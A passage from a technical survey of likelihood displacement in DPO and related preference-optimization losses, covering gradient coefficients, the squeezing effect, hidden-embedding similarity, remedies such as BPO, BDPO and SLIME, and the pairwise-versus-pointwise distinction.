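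### Building the balance into the loss

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, change the coefficients by design. Their balanced preference optimization is unrelated to a density-ratio method with the same initials. In place of DPO's margin, it uses the smaller of two quantities, the chosen response's gain and the rejected response's loss:

$$L_{\text{BPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\tilde z_w,\,-\alpha\beta\tilde z_l)\big)$$

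The setting $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $\tilde z_w$ is below $-\alpha\tilde z_l$, the update pushes only the chosen response up, with $d_w=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde z_w)$ and $d_l=0$. Otherwise it pushes only the rejected response down, with $d_w=0$ and $d_l=\alpha\beta\,\sigma(\alpha\beta\tilde z_l)$. When the gradients overlap, the first kind of step raises both likelihoods and the second lowers both, so no single step satisfies Chen and colleagues' condition.

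Over many steps, however, the loss holds $\tilde z_w$ close to $-\alpha\tilde z_l$. With fixed gradients, this requires the total push on the chosen response to exceed the total push on the rejected one by the factor

$$\frac{s_w\cdot s_l+\alpha\|s_l\|^2}{\|s_w\|^2+\alpha\,s_w\cdot s_l}.$$

In the worked example, this is 1.44 for $\alpha=1$ and 1.31 for $\alpha=0.3$. It always lies inside the interval and approaches the lower limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero. So a loss can violate the condition at every step and still satisfy it on average, without anyone measuring a gradient.

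Sun, Liu and colleagues report rewards that fit this. In their runs with $\alpha=1$, the chosen response's reward stayed positive and kept rising, while it declined in runs with the usual margin. They also prove that the chosen probability can't fall below its reference value once the smaller of the two quantities is positive. This result follows directly from taking a minimum, and doesn't guarantee that training will make that quantity positive.

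They tested BPO on mathematics, with correct answers as chosen responses and incorrect ones as rejected responses. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BPO scored 46.7% and DPO 41.0%, a gain of 5.7 points. The abstract reports the gain over DPO as 11.7 points, but it measures from 35.0%, which is the base model's score. Part of the 5.7-point gain comes from a different outer function. The 46.7% matches their result with SLiC-HF's hinge function, and BPO scored 44.5% with DPO's $-\log\sigma$ at the same $\alpha$ of 0.3.

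Most of the 5.7-point difference in the five-test average also comes from one small test, AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. BPO solved nine of them and DPO two, which accounts for 4.7 points. On Minerva Math, BPO scored 31.2%, below DPO's 39.3%. More convincingly, replacing the margin with the minimum improved the average for all six outer functions tested, by 0.4 to 5.0 points.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes a smaller change. It multiplies only the rejected coefficient by a factor $g$ below 1 once the rejected response becomes unlikely, which raises the coefficient ratio from 1 to $1/g$. In the worked example, any $g$ between 0.61 and 0.83 puts the ratio inside the interval. The gate also makes DPO's coefficients fade later, because less of the rejected response's fall counts toward the margin. The gradient therefore keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability for longer.

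### Where the one-step analysis stops

The interval applies to one pair and one very small step of plain gradient descent. Yuan and colleagues found a case where it fails when they trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short statements, with responses such as "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment". The gradients satisfied the condition for the chosen response's probability to rise, but the probability fell. They suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose.

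Other pairs may also have contributed. In practice, each update averages over a batch, so in a batch of 32 pairs, the other 31 affect the likelihood of any given chosen response. In the sentiment data, the right answer for one statement is the wrong answer for another, so training raises the probability of the same words in some pairs and lowers it in others. Chen and colleagues saw a similar exception with CPO on Mistral-7B. With reward calibration, its ratio was mostly inside the interval, but the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses sometimes fell together briefly.

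The analysis also leaves out the way Adam, the optimizer behind AdamW, rescales each parameter's step. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives when this rescaling cancels an overall factor $\beta$ in the gradient. If the gradient is $\beta h$, the step is

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon/\beta},$$

where $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of $h$ and $h^2$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor has almost no effect unless $\epsilon/\beta$ becomes comparable to $\sqrt{\hat v}$. At equality, the step is half as large as it would be with full cancellation. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and $\beta=0.1$, this happens when the typical gradient entry is about $10^{-7}$. A factor common to both coefficients therefore usually cancels, but their ratio doesn't.

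Adam can also change which case a pair falls into. Suppose a model has two parameters, with $s_w=(3,1)$ and $s_l=(4,-1)$. The squared length of $s_w$ is 10 and its dot product with $s_l$ is 11, so DPO with plain gradient descent lowers the chosen response's probability. If Adam shrinks the first parameter's steps to a quarter of their size, these numbers become 3.25 and 2, and the probability rises. Chen and colleagues calculate the interval from the unscaled gradients, so it may not match the steps that AdamW takes.

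Another approach studies where training would end rather than the path it takes. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on a function $f(t)$ of the probability ratio $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To resist displacement at the optimum, $f$ must have its minimum at a ratio of at least 1. The usual KL divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$, doesn't meet this condition because its minimum is at about 0.37. The condition is necessary, but the paper doesn't prove it sufficient. The result doesn't cover optimizers or step sizes, so it complements the interval but doesn't replace it.

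### Is a falling chosen likelihood always bad?

In some cases a fall is unavoidable. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) considers a reference model that developers have fine-tuned on the chosen responses themselves. For samples from any reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde z]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le0.$$

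So any change in the model's output distribution lowers the average log-likelihood of the reference model's own responses. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has made the reference model reproduce the distribution of the chosen responses, their average log-likelihood must fall too. In practice, SFT matches that distribution only roughly, so the average tends to fall but need not do so in every dataset. In the paper's TL;DR experiment, the rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses declined when SFT came before DPO, while DPO without SFT produced positive rewards.

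Whether a fall in probability matters also depends on where the chosen responses come from. Yuan and colleagues want to avoid a fall when a stronger model wrote the chosen responses, or when they are human solutions to math or coding problems. They consider the ideal behavior unclear when both responses are samples from an earlier version of the model, because the chosen one may only be the less bad of the two.

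In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that assign a higher likelihood to chosen responses also produce better output. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither a higher chosen likelihood nor a larger margin between chosen and rejected likelihoods reliably led to a higher win probability. A curved relationship fitted the results about 25% better than a straight line.

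In these runs, a high chosen likelihood went with better recall of facts, and a slightly lower one went with more varied output. But the data points are checkpoints from the same training runs, so the amount of training varies along with the likelihood, and we can't tell from them whether the likelihood itself caused the difference in quality. Shi and colleagues give two warning signs that the chosen likelihood has fallen too far. One is a drop in the combined probability of the ten most likely next tokens. The other is that the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities among those ten starts to fall after rising.

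A large fall in a response's probability can also come from very few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response had typically lost about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. The whole response is then far less probable even if the model still predicts most of it well. This may help explain why DPO does well in benchmark comparisons despite displacement.

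But Im and colleagues also found that limiting the fall can help. They added a penalty that keeps the combined per-token likelihood of the two responses near its starting value. On the same Llama model, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Their version of DPO also divides log-likelihoods by length, so the penalty may not account for all of the gains. The harm from displacement also depends on which other responses gain the lost probability, and $z_w$ and $z_l$ don't contain that information.

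## Which other responses gain the lost probability

The coefficients $d_w$ and $d_l$ apply to only two responses, but the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. If the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, as happens when their gradients overlap and the rejected response's gradient has the larger norm, other responses must gain it. The coefficients don't show which ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

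The two responses in a preference pair usually have very little probability to begin with. In the worked example, with log-likelihoods of −80 and −200, they together hold about $2\times10^{-35}$ of the total probability, so no user would notice if it moved to other responses. Displacement matters because the same update also changes the probabilities of similar responses, and because the probabilities at a single token position are large.

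### Pushing down an unlikely response

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, each with its own logit. The gradient of $\log p_D$ with respect to the logits is $1-p_D$ for D and $-p_i$ for each other response $i$, so a step of size 1 against it lowers D's logit by 0.99 and raises the others by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. The table shows the result, along with two other steps of the same size.

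| Response | Before | Push D down | Push A down | Push B up and D down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

D loses only 0.008, yet A gains 0.103, mostly from B and C. If only D's logit had fallen, normalization would have raised the other three probabilities in proportion. But the $-p_i$ entries also raise the logit of every other response, and they raise it more for responses that are already likely. For a small step that pushes down response $l$, another response gains only if its probability exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2-p_l$. This threshold is 0.53 when D is pushed down, so only A gains, but it is negative when A is pushed down, so all the others gain.

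In the last column, B is the chosen response and D the rejected one, and both get the same coefficient, as in DPO. The $-p_i$ entries now cancel, and B's probability doubles. A negative push therefore squeezes probability into the top response only where no matching positive push cancels it. Longer responses routinely produce unmatched negative pushes, because once the chosen and rejected responses differ in one token, their later tokens follow different prefixes, and the model gets only the negative push after the rejected prefix.

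### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect and used it to explain why nearly every response they tracked lost probability during DPO. They write the effect of one training step on another response as a product of three factors. The first is the model's next-token distribution minus the target at each token of the training response, times DPO's coefficient. The second measures how much a change after one prefix affects predictions after a different prefix through the shared parameters. The third converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

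In their explanation, offline pairs often come from people or other models, so the rejected response contains tokens that already have low probability under the trained model. Lowering the probability of such a token raises that of the most likely token at that position and lowers that of most others. Probabilities shift the same way in similar contexts, including those in the chosen response. A token in the chosen response can therefore lose probability if it isn't the most likely one at its position, even though the loss also pushes it up directly.

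DPO's coefficient does little to prevent this at the start of training, because it is then the same for every pair, no matter how unlikely the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in vision-language models and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient stays large and noisy even though the loss is already small.

For softmax classifiers, Ren and Sutherland prove that a negative push lowers the probability of its target class and raises that of the most likely other class. In their simulation with 50 classes, pushing down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$ raised the probability of the top class and lowered that of all the others, including three that had been fairly likely. When they pushed down the top class instead, those three gained probability. Their proof covers only the negative push, and they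 leave its interaction with the positive push to future work.

Their language-model experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen response, the rejected response and paraphrases of both all became less likely. But the summed log-probability of the model's top token at each position along the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, which shows that the distributions became much more concentrated. This does not mean any complete response gained that much, because the measure finds the top token at each position given the preceding tokens of the chosen response, not the previous top tokens. The top token can also change during training.

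Later work extends the idea to reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality for single tokens, and *SPS* (2026) argues that it holds for whole sequences. In offline training, the large losses that Im and colleagues found in a few tokens would be consistent with squeezing if those tokens weren't the model's first choice. But overlap between the two responses could also cause these losses.

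### Similar responses and their hidden representations

Razin and colleagues found displacement in a setting where the squeezing argument doesn't apply directly. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Both tokens follow the same prefix, so the $-p_i$ entries cancel. In the reported cases, the chosen token's probability still fell by at least 0.21. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

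A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden representation $h$, and computes each token's logit as the dot product of $h$ and that token's output vector $W$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, so the logit of a third token $z$ changes in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$.

As an invented example, suppose the output vectors are $(2,0)$ for "No", $(2,2)$ for "Never" and $(-2,-1)$ for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0,-2)$, which cancels the component they share, here representing disagreement. A step of size 0.5 along this difference leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If their probabilities started at 0.85, 0.01 and 0.14, "No" falls to 0.69, "Never" falls to 0.001 and "Yes" rises to 0.31. Training also changes the output vectors, which pushes "No" up directly, so whether "No" gains or loses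 probability overall depends on which effect is larger.

Here the most likely token loses probability, whereas under squeezing it would gain. Squeezing shifts probability toward whatever was already most likely under the model, while the geometry of the output vectors shifts it toward whatever resembles the difference between the responses. A real update to a long response presumably involves both effects.

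For responses with many tokens, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden representations along each response, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the left side of the condition for displacement under equal coefficients, $s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_w\|^2>0$, but uses hidden representations instead of likelihood gradients, so computing it takes only a forward pass. The substitution comes from a simplified model in which hidden representations are free parameters and a group of mostly positive weights is set to 1.

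CHES predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on separate sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Without exception, the higher the score, the more the log-likelihood of the chosen response fell, and at the low end the log-likelihood rose. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden representations predicted this. However, CHES partly reflects length. Almost all the dot products between hidden representations are positive, so a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one tends to get a high score.

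*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to similar responses but measure similarity differently. The edit-distance result shows that the choice of measure matters.

### Training toward refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses per prompt. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model determined which was preferred. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals.

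After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

In most of these pairs, both responses are refusals, as with "No" and "Never". Training raises the probability of one refusal and lowers that of the other, and the model becomes less likely to refuse in general. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer mostly had lower length-normalized CHES scores.

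The rejected responses were the model's own samples, which Ren and Sutherland expect to cause less squeezing because they are more likely under the model, so squeezing doesn't fully explain the drop. The coefficients don't explain it either, since they start the same whether a pair contains two refusals or only one. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop, as its larger $d_w$ would suggest. Discarding pairs with high CHES scores raised the refusal rate further without changing the loss.

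### A string that appears in neither response

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze DPO's optimum in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, DPO reaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen responses' probabilities stay above zero. The chosen probabilities can be arbitrarily small, with nearly all the probability on responses outside the data. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training reaches a solution, but not which solutions are optimal.

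That result describes only the possible endpoints of training. To show where training actually goes, Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and gives each token one parameter. They start with all parameters at zero and train on one pair of equal-length responses. Each DPO step moves the parameters along the difference in token counts between the two responses. By their proposition, probability moves from the chosen response toward a string that repeats the token with the largest count difference.

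In an example with a four-word vocabulary, the chosen response is "good clear answer" and the rejected one is "good clear reply". Their word counts differ only in "answer" and "reply", so training raises the parameter of "answer" to $\tau$ and lowers that of "reply" to $-\tau$. Every three-word string starts with a probability of 1/64, or 0.016. At $\tau=2$, the probability of the rejected string has fallen to 0.0002 and that of the chosen one to 0.009, while the probability of "answer answer answer", which appears in neither response, has risen to 0.47.

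The chosen string's probability first rises, to 0.021 at $\tau=0.5$. This is compatible with the theory, because Fisch and colleagues prove only that an upper bound on this probability falls steadily. A real language model also takes preceding words into account, so the example doesn't show that one would repeat a single word. But the cause is the same as in the "No" and "Never" example. The update contains only what distinguishes the two responses, and a third response can have more of that than the chosen one does.

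### Remedies that change the coefficients

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, compare DPO with three modifications. DPO+NLL adds an SFT term with weight $\lambda$. DPOP (DPO-Positive) subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response falls below its reference likelihood. Their own method, bounded DPO or BDPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the current and reference models:

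$$L_{\text{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\tilde z_w-\beta\log(\mu e^{\tilde z_l}+1-\mu)\big)$$

The share $\mu$ is usually 0.5. The second term can't fall below $\beta\log(1-\mu)$, however unlikely the rejected response becomes, so beyond some point the margin can grow only if the chosen response becomes more likely. Cho and colleagues motivate the method partly with the mistaken argument about derivatives with respect to probabilities, but the method doesn't depend on that argument.

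Differentiating the losses gives these coefficient ratios. The last two columns use $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ for DPO+NLL and $\mu=0.5$.

| Loss | $d_w/d_l$ | Just after the start | Worked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO+NLL | $1+\lambda/(\beta\sigma(-\beta\tilde m))$ | 21 | 27 |
| DPOP | $1+\lambda$ if $\tilde z_w<0$, otherwise 1 | $1+\lambda$ or 1 | 1 |
| BDPO | $1+\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}e^{-\tilde z_l}$ | 2 | 21 |

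The toy test has four prompts with four responses each. The preference data includes one pair of responses per prompt and leaves out the other two. DPO and DPOP failed to suppress some of the left-out responses. On one prompt, DPOP left the chosen response almost exactly at its reference probability. DPO+NLL and BDPO raised the chosen response's probability and suppressed the other responses.

For the chosen response, much of this is predictable from the coefficients. DPOP strengthens the positive push only below the reference likelihood, so it acts as a floor. DPO+NLL always has a positive push of at least $\lambda$. BDPO's ratio grows as the rejected response becomes less likely and shrinks if that response becomes more likely again. With fixed, overlapping gradients, this moves the ratio toward the upper limit of the disentanglement band.

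In the toy task, a chosen response can reach a probability near 1, which leaves almost nothing for other responses. In a language model, the chosen response's probability could rise from $e^{-80}$ to $e^{-40}$ and still leave virtually all the probability on other responses. We can therefore predict from the coefficients that BDPO protects the chosen response, but not that the model's other responses stay good.

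With a single training pair, BDPO guarantees a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. The expression inside $\sigma$ starts at zero and stays at or above zero if the loss never rises, so $\tilde z_w\ge\log(1-\mu)$. At $\mu=0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises, so the bound isn't guaranteed for each pair.

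On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the three modifications of DPO (BDPO, DPOP and DPO+NLL) all raised the likelihood of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, while DPO lowered both. DPO+NLL moved far from the reference model. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow 541 instructions, BDPO scored 27.2, DPOP 26.5, DPO+NLL 26.0 and DPO 25.3. With Qwen2.5-7B, BDPO scored 74.3 and DPO 72.7. These are single runs, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

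### Remedies the coefficients can't describe

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, put a floor under the rejected response's individual tokens. Their loss has an SFT term on the chosen response, a term that widens the margin between average log-probabilities up to 1.5, and a penalty on every rejected token $t$ with a low probability $p_t$:

$$\lambda_l\,\text{softplus}(-\log p_t-\delta)^{2.5},\qquad \text{softplus}(u)=\log(1+e^u)$$

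At the paper's settings, $\lambda_l=0.1$ and $\delta=1.25$, the penalty is negligible for likely tokens and grows quickly for unlikely ones. If the margin is zero, the loss pushes a rejected token's probability down when it is above about 1.6% and up when it is below. Once the margin reaches 1.5, the loss only pushes rejected tokens up. Tokens in the same rejected response can therefore move in opposite directions, which a single $d_l$ can't describe.

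This targets squeezing directly by no longer pushing down tokens that are already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* applies the same idea through a gate on the whole rejected response. Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on three recent small models. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of 10, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Model | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: SLIME | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SLIME |
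|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

The MT-Bench gains are consistent, but the Arena-Hard differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty. On Gemma, removing the floor lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.74, while removing the SFT term lowered it to 5.21. The SFT term therefore contributed more, and unlike the floor, it fits the two-coefficient form, as a stronger push on the chosen response. Benchmark scores can't establish that the floor worked by preventing squeezing.

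Ren and Sutherland's remedy keeps DPO unchanged but trains on both responses during the preceding SFT stage, so the rejected response is no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, a Qwen1.5-1.8B model trained this way was slightly worse than one trained the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons according to both GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The top-token probabilities also rose less. If each run uses its own SFT model as the reference, DPO's initial coefficients are identical in both, so nobody could have predicted the improvement from them. Some of the improvement may come from the extra SFT examples.

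Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the data and the loss unchanged. Their analysis finds that negative pushes make the model's prediction errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Sharpness-aware minimization counters this by shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then using the gradient from that point for the update. Their version shifts only the output layer, which adds little computation. The formulas for $d_w$ and $d_l$ stay the same, but the update evaluates them and the likelihood gradients at the shifted parameters.

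## Pairwise and pointwise losses

A pairwise loss compares the reward scores of two responses, while a pointwise loss evaluates each score separately. Both terms come from research on ranking search results, where pairwise losses often worked better. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses affects the quality of an aligned model more than the choice of reward score, and they propose a mechanism that could explain why.

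### Raising both scores together

Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The two classes have the forms

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\phi(r_w-r_l),\qquad L_{\text{point}}=\psi_+(r_w)+\psi_-(r_l).$$

Now add the same number $c$ to both scores. The pairwise loss doesn't change, because $c$ cancels in the difference. The derivative with respect to $c$, which we can call the shift derivative, is the sum of the derivatives with respect to the two scores:

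$$\text{pairwise: }\ \phi'-\phi'=0,\qquad \text{pointwise: }\ \psi_+'(r_w)+\psi_-'(r_l).$$

If a prompt has several pairs, each contributes its own $\phi'-\phi'$, so the total is still zero. The pointwise sum is zero only for particular combinations of scores. A pointwise loss favors lowering the average of the two scores, which we call their level, when the sum is positive, and raising it when the sum is negative.

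Conversely, if adding the same constant $c$ to both rewards never changes a loss, then setting $c=-r_l$ gives $L(r_w,r_l)=L(r_w-r_l,\,0)$, so the loss is pairwise. Only affine losses, such as $-r_w+r_l$, are both pairwise and pointwise.

ASFT's alignment terms are $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$, and their derivatives with respect to $r_w$ and $r_l$ are $\sigma(r_w)-1$ and $\sigma(r_l)$. The table compares these derivatives with DPO's for two pairs that both have a margin of 1. The scores already include the factor $\beta$.

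| Scores $(r_w, r_l)$ | ASFT: chosen, rejected | ASFT: sum | DPO: chosen, rejected | DPO: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −0.12, +0.73 | +0.61 | −0.27, +0.27 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | −0.73, +0.12 | −0.61 | −0.27, +0.27 | 0 |

ASFT mostly pushes the rejected score down in the first case and the chosen score up in the second, while DPO treats the two cases alike.

The theorem describes what the loss favors, but not how training changes the level. In the earlier example with gradients of length 10 and 14, a DPO step changed the two log-likelihoods by −20 and −76, so their average fell by 48 even though DPO's shift derivative is always zero.

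### What the level means

A preference label contains no information about the right level for the two responses' scores. At the optimum of RLHF, a response's score $\beta\tilde z$ is its true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, the prompt-dependent offset that cancels in DPO. Suppose $\beta=1$, the chosen and rejected responses have true rewards of 2 and 1, and the reference model nearly always gives other answers. If those answers all have a reward of 0, $\log Z$ is about 0 and the optimal scores are about 2 and 1. If they all have a reward of 3, $\log Z$ is about 3 and the optimal scores are about −1 and −2, because the reference model's usual answers are better than both responses in the pair.

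DPO allows either level. DIL-BCE, which applies ASFT's function to $\tilde z$, pushes the level down in the first case and up in the second, even though both were already correct.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (*Cal-DPO*, 2024) regard the same invariance as a defect because it permits likelihood displacement. They therefore want $\tilde z$ to equal the true reward divided by $\beta$. When the true rewards are unknown, they assign a reward of ½ to every chosen response and −½ to every rejected one. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, the chosen reward fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive and kept rising with Cal-DPO.

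This notion of calibration leaves out $\log Z(x)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the target for a chosen response is $\tilde z=5$, which means the response should be 148 times as likely as under the reference model. A model can meet this target for a few rare training responses, but not for a set of responses whose total probability under the reference model is more than 0.7%, because their new probabilities would add up to more than 1.

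### ASFT, ORPO and binary cross-entropy

ASFT and ORPO both score a response by its log-odds, which the sigmoid turns back into a probability:

$$\sigma(o)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}}=p,\qquad \sigma(-o)=1-p.$$

ASFT's alignment terms, $-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$, are binary cross-entropy (BCE) with $p$ as the predicted probability of "yes". DIL-BCE uses the same classifier loss.

ORPO takes the sigmoid of the difference between the two log-odds:

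$$\sigma(o_w-o_l)=\frac{p_w(1-p_l)}{S},\qquad S=p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w).$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives ASFT's two terms plus $\log S$. Both methods add the same SFT loss, so ORPO's full loss is ASFT's plus $\lambda\log S$. $S$ is the probability that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$ happens, so it can't exceed 1 and $\log S$ is never positive.

Gorbatovski and colleagues state this result for probabilities that sum to at most 1, but the proof doesn't need that condition. This matters for their experiments, which use average log-probabilities per token, because the resulting values of $p$ can easily sum to more than 1 (for example, 0.7 and 0.6).

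The relation is a special case of a result that Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove for DPO's scores and that holds for any others. Start from the product

$$(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{r_l})=1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}+e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is the BCE loss, and the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The other two terms are positive, so the BCE loss is always larger. Subtracting a number $\delta$ from both scores leaves the DPO loss unchanged, and the extra terms are smallest when $\delta$ is the average of the two scores, $(r_w+r_l)/2$.

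With that choice, the shifted scores are plus and minus half the margin, and the BCE loss becomes $-2\log\sigma\big((r_w-r_l)/2\big)$. Removing each pair's level therefore turns the pointwise loss into a pairwise one, which is DPO with half the $\beta$ and twice the weight.

Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to a single running average over the whole dataset so that their method also works when each prompt has only one response. This removes the overall level of the scores but keeps the differences between prompts.

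### Losses that fit neither class cleanly

Gorbatovski and colleagues classify Cal-DPO as pointwise, but rearranging its two squared errors separates the margin from the level:

$$\Big(\tilde z_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\tilde z_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2=\frac12\Big(\tilde z_w-\tilde z_l-\frac1\beta\Big)^2+\frac12\big(\tilde z_w+\tilde z_l\big)^2.$$

The first square on the right is an IPO-style loss with a target margin of $1/\beta$, so Cal-DPO is a pairwise loss plus a penalty that pulls each pair's level toward zero. Calling it pointwise is still reasonable in practice. At the $\beta$ of 0.0003 that worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, the squared errors contribute about 3,333 to each coefficient at the start of training and the DPO-style term contributes 0.5, so the loss is nearly a sum of one term per response.

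CPO adds the chosen-only term $-z_w$ to a pairwise loss, so its shift derivative is always −1. Unlike ASFT and Cal-DPO, it pushes every pair's level up equally, whether the level is high or low. The original ORPO loss is a similar mixture because it includes an SFT term, which Gorbatovski and colleagues remove before classifying ORPO as pairwise.

SimPO is pairwise even though its coefficients are unequal, because the shift theorem is about reward scores, whereas $d_w$ and $d_l$ are derivatives with respect to log-likelihoods. SimPO's score is $z/n$, so adding 0.1 to both scores in the worked pair means adding 10 to the log-likelihood of the 100-token response and 20 to that of the 200-token one. ORPO's log-odds also make its coefficients unequal, even for responses of equal length, because the same change in $z$ changes the log-odds more when $p$ is high.

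KTO is pointwise apart from its batch-based reference point $k$. If every score in the batch rises by the same amount, $k$ rises by that amount too, as long as the estimate is positive, and the loss stays the same. But the gradient treats $k$ as a constant, so its derivative with respect to such a shift is nonzero. A shift in only one prompt's scores doesn't cancel out either.

We can think of these methods as differing in what they compare a response with. DPO compares it with the other response in the pair, KTO with a batch average, and ASFT with a fixed value of zero.

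The next table gives shift derivatives for the worked pair, where $\tilde z_w=2$ and $\tilde z_l=-3$. ASFT uses per-token averages, as in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, so $p_w=0.45$ and $p_l=0.37$. If it used the whole response's probability instead, $p_l$ would be $e^{-200}$ and the rejected term would have almost no gradient. KTO uses $\beta=0.1$, $k=0$ and weights of 1.

| Loss | Shift derivative | Worked pair |
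|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO without SFT term | 0 | 0 |
| CPO | −1 | −1 |
| Cal-DPO | $2(\tilde z_w+\tilde z_l)$ | −2 |
| ASFT without SFT term | $p_w+p_l-1$ | −0.18 |
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(\tilde z_w)+\sigma(\tilde z_l)-1$ | −0.07 |
| KTO | $\beta\sigma'(\beta(k-\tilde z_l))-\beta\sigma'(\beta(\tilde z_w-k))$ | −0.0003 |

Chen and colleagues divide losses differently, into entangled and disentangled ones:

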